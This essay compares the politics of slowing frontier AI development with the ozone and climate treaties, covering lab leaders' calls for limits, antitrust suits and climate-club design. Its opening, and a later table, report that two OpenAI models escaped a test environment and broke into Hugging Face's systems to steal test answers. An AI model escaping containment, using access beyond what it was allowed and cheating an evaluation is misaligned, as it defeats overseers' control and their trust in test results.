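In 2026, the developers themselves began to ask for limits. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down automated AI development, but they didn't yet ask any company to slow down.

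The statement acknowledged the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a classic collective action problem.

In September, Amodei went further and called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk responded favourably the same day. On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and independent audits, and place outside evaluators inside the companies. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. He suggested that the government should be able to block the training or release of a model.

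*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that other leaders called for limits at about the same time. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation". These leaders agreed that rules were needed but had not yet agreed which rules to adopt.

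These events help to test why companies build AI, because each explanation predicts something different:

| Why a company builds AI | Would it slow down much alone? | Would it support a law that slowed everyone down? |
|---|---|---|
| It fears losing to less careful rivals | No | Yes, if its rivals must obey too |
| It thinks the risk is small | No | No |
| It thinks it is the safest builder | Only if it can keep its lead | Yes, if the law restrains the others |
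| It mainly wants profit and market share | No | Only if the law hurts its competitors more |

These leaders' public support for a law is evidence against the idea that they simply think the risk is small, and it fits the free-rider account well. So does the gap between what Anthropic does alone and what it wants from everyone. The company is trying out a waiting period of only 14 days, while Amodei proposes one four to six times as long for the whole industry. Similarly, countries in Barrett's model make small cuts alone and much larger ones under a treaty.

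But Anthropic has done more on its own than a pure free rider would. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. Six weeks is a substantial delay, since Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident. Like conditional cooperators in the public-goods game, a company may be willing to go first if it expects others to follow.

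The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems. The company's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have thought that a safer company would be worth more, or that the delay was too short to matter, and one morning's price isn't enough to tell which. A commenter on LessWrong wondered whether Anthropic had just finished training one group of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. An outside evaluator with access to the company's training plans could determine whether this was so.

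### Regulatory capture and an alleged cartel

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but the many businesses that build small custom models can't. An annual cost of $20 million, for example, would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million.

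This is a good objection to rules that apply to everyone, but a law can exempt small models. The objection also applies to only some parts of Amodei's plan. Audits and paperwork burden small companies most, whereas waiting periods and government power to stop a training run mostly affect companies at the frontier. A speed limit could still help the leader by making it harder to overtake. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. But if the plan served only to protect Anthropic's lead, we would expect its rivals to oppose it. Their support makes it more likely that the companies face a shared problem, though they may also have hoped that a slowdown would hurt the leader most.

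*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had also asked why companies need the government's permission to slow down. In the race model, the answer is that a team that slows down alone mostly just helps a rival win. Companies could try making a deal to slow down together, but competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to compete less.

On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. They cited the July statement as evidence that the coordination had started earlier. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

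If the plaintiffs are right about the law, companies can't agree to slow down together, and each would lose the most by slowing down alone. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, while Altman thought companies could begin without one. There are good reasons for competition law to be strict, since companies in any industry could use safety as an excuse to raise prices. A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies wouldn't need a private agreement.

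### What companies do when there is a bill

Companies' lobbying on specific bills is better evidence of what they want than their speeches. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. It would have covered every large developer doing business in the state, so a company that wanted equal limits for all had a reason to support it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic asked for changes before concluding that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

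In 2025, Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a political group that launched with more than $100 million to oppose strict state AI laws. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. This looks more like the distributive conflict over climate policy than an industry asking for limits. Brockman may have changed his mind since, as AI has become much more capable. He may also want a single national law, which Leading the Future says it prefers to differing state laws. The bills now before Congress will be a better test, because they would let the government block dangerous models nationwide.

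The US government could make every American developer slow down at once, which a company trapped in a race should want. Free-riding between companies therefore doesn't explain why Congress had passed no such law by early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Fear of China is part of the reason. Amodei shares this fear and wants to keep restrictions on chip exports, though he also wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on safety. Sacks gave another reason when he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". Trump has called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". If officials don't believe in the danger, that would explain why they don't act, even without a free-rider problem.

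### How the problem differs from climate change

Fewer people would have to agree on AI than on climate change. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, while a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. Olson's theory suggests that small groups cooperate more easily. But in the race model, even two teams can be dangerous if they are hostile enough and well informed about each other. The group may also grow. Axios reported in July that models anyone can download were catching up and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any one company or government.

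Cheating on an AI agreement could be more tempting than cheating on a climate treaty. A country that keeps burning coal saves some money, but a developer that ignores a limit its rivals accept might win the whole market. One careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster, as in the weakest-link problems Barrett described. Cheating is also harder to detect with AI, because outsiders can't easily tell how carefully a company trains its models, while governments can estimate one another's emissions fairly well. This is why Amodei wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

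The harm from AI could also come much sooner than the harm from climate change. Today's executives may live to suffer the consequences, so indifference to later generations is a weaker explanation for their choices. But there is also less time to learn how to cooperate. Countries signed their first climate convention in 1992 and are still revising their pledges, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

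AI developers also talk about the danger far more openly than oil companies such as ExxonMobil did. Oil executives could expect to escape the worst effects of climate change, while AI executives would die in an extinction like everyone else. Sharing the risk may make them more willing to accept limits, but by itself it adds only their own lives to what they have to protect, and a fortune in shares can easily outweigh a small risk of dying.

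Many other people also have money at stake. Axios reported that about 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one third of American wealth was in those shares. A coal phase-out mainly threatens particular companies and towns, which governments can compensate, as Germany did. A slowdown in AI could reduce the savings of millions of people who have never worked in the industry, and a government would find it much harder to compensate them all.

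## When have societies acted in time, and why then?

In 1987, governments agreed to halve the use of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Ten years later they negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, which did little to slow climate change. People were presumably no more rational or patient in 1987 than in 1997, so a general human failing can't explain why only the first treaty worked.

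### How governments saved the ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in fridges and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Scientists had recently linked ozone loss to skin cancer. According to *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 their government banned CFCs in most of them. Purely selfish people would have kept buying the sprays, since one shopper has almost no effect on the ozone layer, but giving them up required little sacrifice.

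Producers resisted at first. An executive at DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative". European governments refused to follow the American ban, and Britain, which exported CFCs, listened closely to its own large producer, Imperial Chemical Industries.

In 1985, scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957. The next year DuPont, which had made progress on safe substitutes for CFCs, backed an international limit on them. Sunstein isn't certain why, but thinks the company probably saw a chance to sell new products in which it had an advantage over foreign rivals. CFCs also weren't especially profitable.

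The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that controls would cost the country $21 billion. If every country took part, Americans would gain $3,575 billion, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. If the United States acted alone, Americans would still gain $1,373 billion, or about $65 for every dollar spent.

Acting alone, however, would mainly have delayed the damage. The agency expected half of the ozone layer to disappear by 2100 without controls, 49 percent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 percent under a treaty. It also counted deaths up to 2165 and used a low discount rate, so many of the people it counted were Americans not yet born. Officials were evidently willing to count later generations when protecting them cost little.

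At the talks in Montreal, the Americans wanted a 95 percent cut and the Europeans wanted a freeze. They settled on a 50 percent cut by 1998, and later strengthened this to a complete phase-out. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help with their costs. The treaty also banned members from trading CFCs, and products containing them, with countries that stayed out. As Barrett points out, members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because carrying it out would have helped members stop production from moving abroad.

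The ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by around 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026), but NOAA (2026), the American weather and oceans agency, attributes its size to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track.

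### Why Kyoto turned out differently

Sunstein compares what each treaty seemed to offer the United States when politicians were deciding. The Kyoto figures come from an influential study by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all members comply | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| Montreal's cuts, United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
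| Kyoto, all members comply | $12 billion | $325 billion |
| Kyoto's cuts, United States alone | About zero | $325 billion |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. Kyoto's benefits were small partly because developing countries had no emissions limits. Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to prevent only 0.03°C of warming by 2100.

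The United States and Europe also switched positions. European governments had been reluctant to limit ozone-depleting chemicals, but they pushed for limits on greenhouse gases while the United States held back. Sunstein thinks costs explain much of this. Germany's target looked demanding, but its emissions had already fallen by 10 percent since 1990 because East German industry had collapsed. Russia promised not to exceed its 1990 level when it was already emitting 30 percent less.

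The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that a country's total costs and benefits don't decide its policy, because some groups have more influence than others. The ozone case can't show whether this is right, because by 1987 the United States as a whole and its largest CFC producer both stood to gain. The American government began asking for a worldwide aerosol ban in 1983, over its own industry's objections, but the ban would have imposed almost no new costs on American companies.

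The estimates may also have been wrong. If Bilal and Känzig are right about how much warming damages the American economy, large emissions cuts would have paid for themselves, and the United States rejected them because its economists had underestimated the danger. That misjudgement would have little to do with the psychology of ordinary voters.

Barrett puts more weight on the design of the treaties. Kyoto had no penalty for staying out. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period, but it could insist on a looser target for that period before agreeing to join. Montreal's cuts were permanent, while Kyoto's first targets covered only five years. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and by 2007 Montreal had cut greenhouse gas emissions four times as much as Kyoto was meant to.

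### A danger that one country can deal with

One country can search for dangerous asteroids on everyone's behalf, so the search doesn't require a treaty. Fragments of a comet struck Jupiter in 1994, and in 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide. It reached that goal in just over a decade, for a few million dollars a year.

Suppose such an asteroid hits the Earth once every 500,000 years and kills a quarter of humanity. That averages about 170 American deaths a year, and preventing them would be worth $1.7 billion at $10 million per life. Even if the search had only a 1 percent chance of leading to a successful defence, it would be worth $17 million a year to Americans alone. The United States could therefore pay for the whole search and still gain more than it spent.

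Governments have prepared for asteroid impacts even though nobody alive has seen one kill millions of people, so a lack of experience doesn't always stop them from acting, but the price still matters. In 2005, Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA had found fewer than half by then, and it has since postponed the launch of a space telescope for the job, which will cost more than $1 billion.

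### Making it expensive to stay out

In 2015, Nordhaus proposed a "climate club", whose members would all charge the same carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In the ten-country version of Barrett's treaty model, a country gains 50 by staying in a full treaty and 81.5 by leaving. A tariff that cost a departing country more than 31.5 would therefore give it a reason to stay.

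All 15 regions in Nordhaus's model joined the climate club when the carbon price was no more than $25 a tonne and the tariff was above 10 percent. In *The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements*, Bourany (2025) calculated that the best combination for the world was a carbon tax of $110 a tonne and a 50 percent tariff on outsiders, with every country joining except a few fossil-fuel producers. The paper's summary lists these as Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, and its introduction adds other former Soviet countries. If countries did not free-ride, the best tax would be $130, so in this model tariffs solve most of that problem.

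Tariffs can't solve the whole problem, because they can't cost a country more than it gains from trade. Russia and Iran earn a lot from oil and gas and gain relatively little from other trade, so they would join only if the tax were very low. Several countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Africa would also stay out if the tax were above $110. Tariffs aimed at oil and gas would work better, and in the model they get every country to join.

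Nobody has tried this. The G7 countries founded a Climate Club in 2022, but it has no common carbon price and no tariffs. Bourany's model also assumes that governments do what is best for their country as a whole, but a real government might stay out to protect its coal industry.

The nearest thing in practice is the European Union's carbon border charge, which has been fully in force since January 2026 (Neder, *A guide to the EU CBAM*, 2026). It makes importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, electricity and hydrogen pay for the carbon emitted in making them. But no importer has paid yet, because the certificates for 2026 imports only go on sale on 1 February 2027 (Silva, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, 2026). It is too early to say how the charge has affected emissions.

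The charge may already be influencing other governments. Importers can deduct any carbon price paid abroad, and the rules now recognise Turkey's carbon market (Haas, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, 2026). Suppose making a shipment of Turkish steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide and the European price is €80 a tonne. If Turkey has no carbon price, the EU collects €160. If Turkey charges €50 a tonne, Turkey collects €100 and the EU €60, for the same total. Turkey passed the law for its carbon market in 2025, shortly before the charge took effect, though it had been considering such a market for years.

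On 1 December, EU negotiators agreed to extend the EU's carbon border levy to 417 more products from 2028, which would raise the yearly value of the imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion. The EU's Council and Parliament still have to adopt the deal formally (EUbusiness, *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). The deal would also allow temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances" (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026), so exporters may hope to win exemptions by lobbying.

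A border charge on carbon is a much weaker threat than a club's tariff. In Bourany's model, a dollar's worth of goods typically carries about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a charge of $110 a tonne adds only about 3 percent to the price. Replacing the 50 percent tariff would take a charge of $1,250 a tonne. Barrett argues more generally that border charges can stop companies from escaping a carbon price by moving abroad, but leave most of the incentive to free-ride in place.

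### Giving later generations a voice

If governments neglect later generations because those generations can't vote, one remedy is to appoint someone to speak for them. Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007, with powers to investigate complaints, take part in court cases and challenge harmful projects. A few years later, under a new constitution, the office lost its independence and its head became a deputy to the general human rights ombudsman. Israel's parliament set up a similar commission in 2001 and let it lapse after one term.

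Hungary's ombudsman may still have had some influence. In 2018, partly to protect groundwater for later generations, the Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let people drill wells without a permit. The ombudsman had opposed the law, but the president brought the case, so the court might well have ruled the same way without the ombudsman.

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who can advise and criticise public bodies but can't overrule them. In the best-known case, the commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway near Newport that would have cost more than £1 billion. First Minister Mark Drakeford cancelled it in 2019, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. He gave the cost and the damage to the environment as his reasons. Howe's advice may have made a difference, but the government was short of money and had other reasons to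 cancel the road.

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence. In a Japanese experiment that Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues published in 2017, small groups chose between taking more for themselves and leaving more for the next group. When one member was assigned to speak for future generations, groups chose the sustainable option 60 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent otherwise. But the stakes were small, and nobody could abolish the role if it became inconvenient. Advice alone is probably a weak remedy when a lot of money is at stake. In Hauser and colleagues' experiment, voting saved the shared pool only when the result bound everyone.

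### Paying the losers and making the alternative cheap

When organised groups that would lose from a policy block it, compensating them should help. In 2018, Spain's Socialist government agreed with unions to close most of the country's coal mines in return for early retirement, retraining and investment in mining areas, at a cost of about €250 million. Diane Bolet, Fergus Green and Mikel González-Eguino found that the party's vote share in coal-mining towns then rose by nearly two percentage points compared with similar places. This is good evidence that compensation can make a vote-losing policy win votes. Spain was an easy case, though, because it had only a couple of thousand coal miners left.

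Cheap clean energy reduces the need for compensation, because fewer people lose by switching. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new large solar farms cost about 90 percent less in 2023 than in 2010. Much of the early demand came from Germany, which from 2000 guaranteed high prices to anyone who generated solar power. Chinese manufacturers then expanded production and drove costs down further. German electricity customers eventually paid more than €20 billion a year to support renewable energy, while people in other countries got most of the benefit from cheaper panels. A country that only wanted to free ride would not have done this, though German politicians also hoped to build a new export industry.

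In 2024, Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels, mostly because households and businesses wanted cheaper and more reliable electricity. People who buy panels to save money don't need to believe in climate change, so low prices are a powerful remedy. But cheap solar power does less to cut emissions from steel and air travel, where clean alternatives are still expensive, and coal companies still have a reason to fight it.

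### Were these problems just easy?

One objection is that people pick their examples after the fact, and that the problems societies have solved were cheap to solve. Barrett partly agrees, calling the starting conditions for the ozone treaty "unusually favourable", but he says that protecting the ozone layer looks easy "only in hindsight". In 1982, members of the American delegation said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

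The government had estimated the costs and benefits before it signed in 1987, though, so the low cost was already apparent. The fact that societies solve cheap problems first also suggests that people aren't simply blind to slow and invisible dangers. If they were, we would expect them to have failed on ozone too.

Some problems went unsolved for a long time even though they were cheap to solve. Lead in petrol harmed children in the countries that burned it, so no government had to wait for the others. Free-riding between countries therefore can't explain why Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. Immediate harm doesn't always lead to action either. Bacteria that resist antibiotics already kill people, and *Learning from the Montreal Protocol to improve the global governance of antimicrobial resistance* puts the cost of containing them at $4 billion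 to $9 billion a year. By the end of 2022, donors had committed only about $26.6 million to the international fund for this purpose, though countries also spend their own money on it.

A fair test would score many dangers on the same features before anyone knew the outcome, and nobody seems to have done this. Still, ozone and asteroids have a good deal in common. In both cases the United States would have gained by acting alone, the solution was cheap, no powerful industry stood to lose much, and people had a vivid warning before the worst could happen. The ozone treaty also needed a penalty for outsiders. Climate change and AI have only some of these advantages:

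| What helped | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A large country gains by acting alone | Yes for the cheapest cuts, disputed for the rest | Probably for safety research, doubtful for slowing down |
| The solution is cheap | Increasingly for electricity and cars | Nobody knows |
| Producers can profit from the solution | Solar companies can, coal companies can't | Partly, since customers pay for reliability |
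| A vivid warning comes first | Yes, but it is spread over many separate disasters | Perhaps, such as the break-in at Hugging Face |
| Outsiders pay a penalty | Only through the EU's border charge | No |

AI most clearly lacks a safe substitute. A fridge keeps food just as cold without CFCs, but the abilities that make an AI model dangerous may be the same ones that customers pay for. If researchers found a cheap way to make very capable models safe, AI would look much more like the ozone problem. The companies that owned the method might then lobby for a law requiring it, much as DuPont supported limits on CFCs.

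A penalty for countries outside a safety agreement may be easier to arrange. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so the countries where they operate could reserve those chips for members. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, but mainly to stay ahead, and China can't get the chips by accepting safety rules. The penalty will also weaken as China learns to make better chips.
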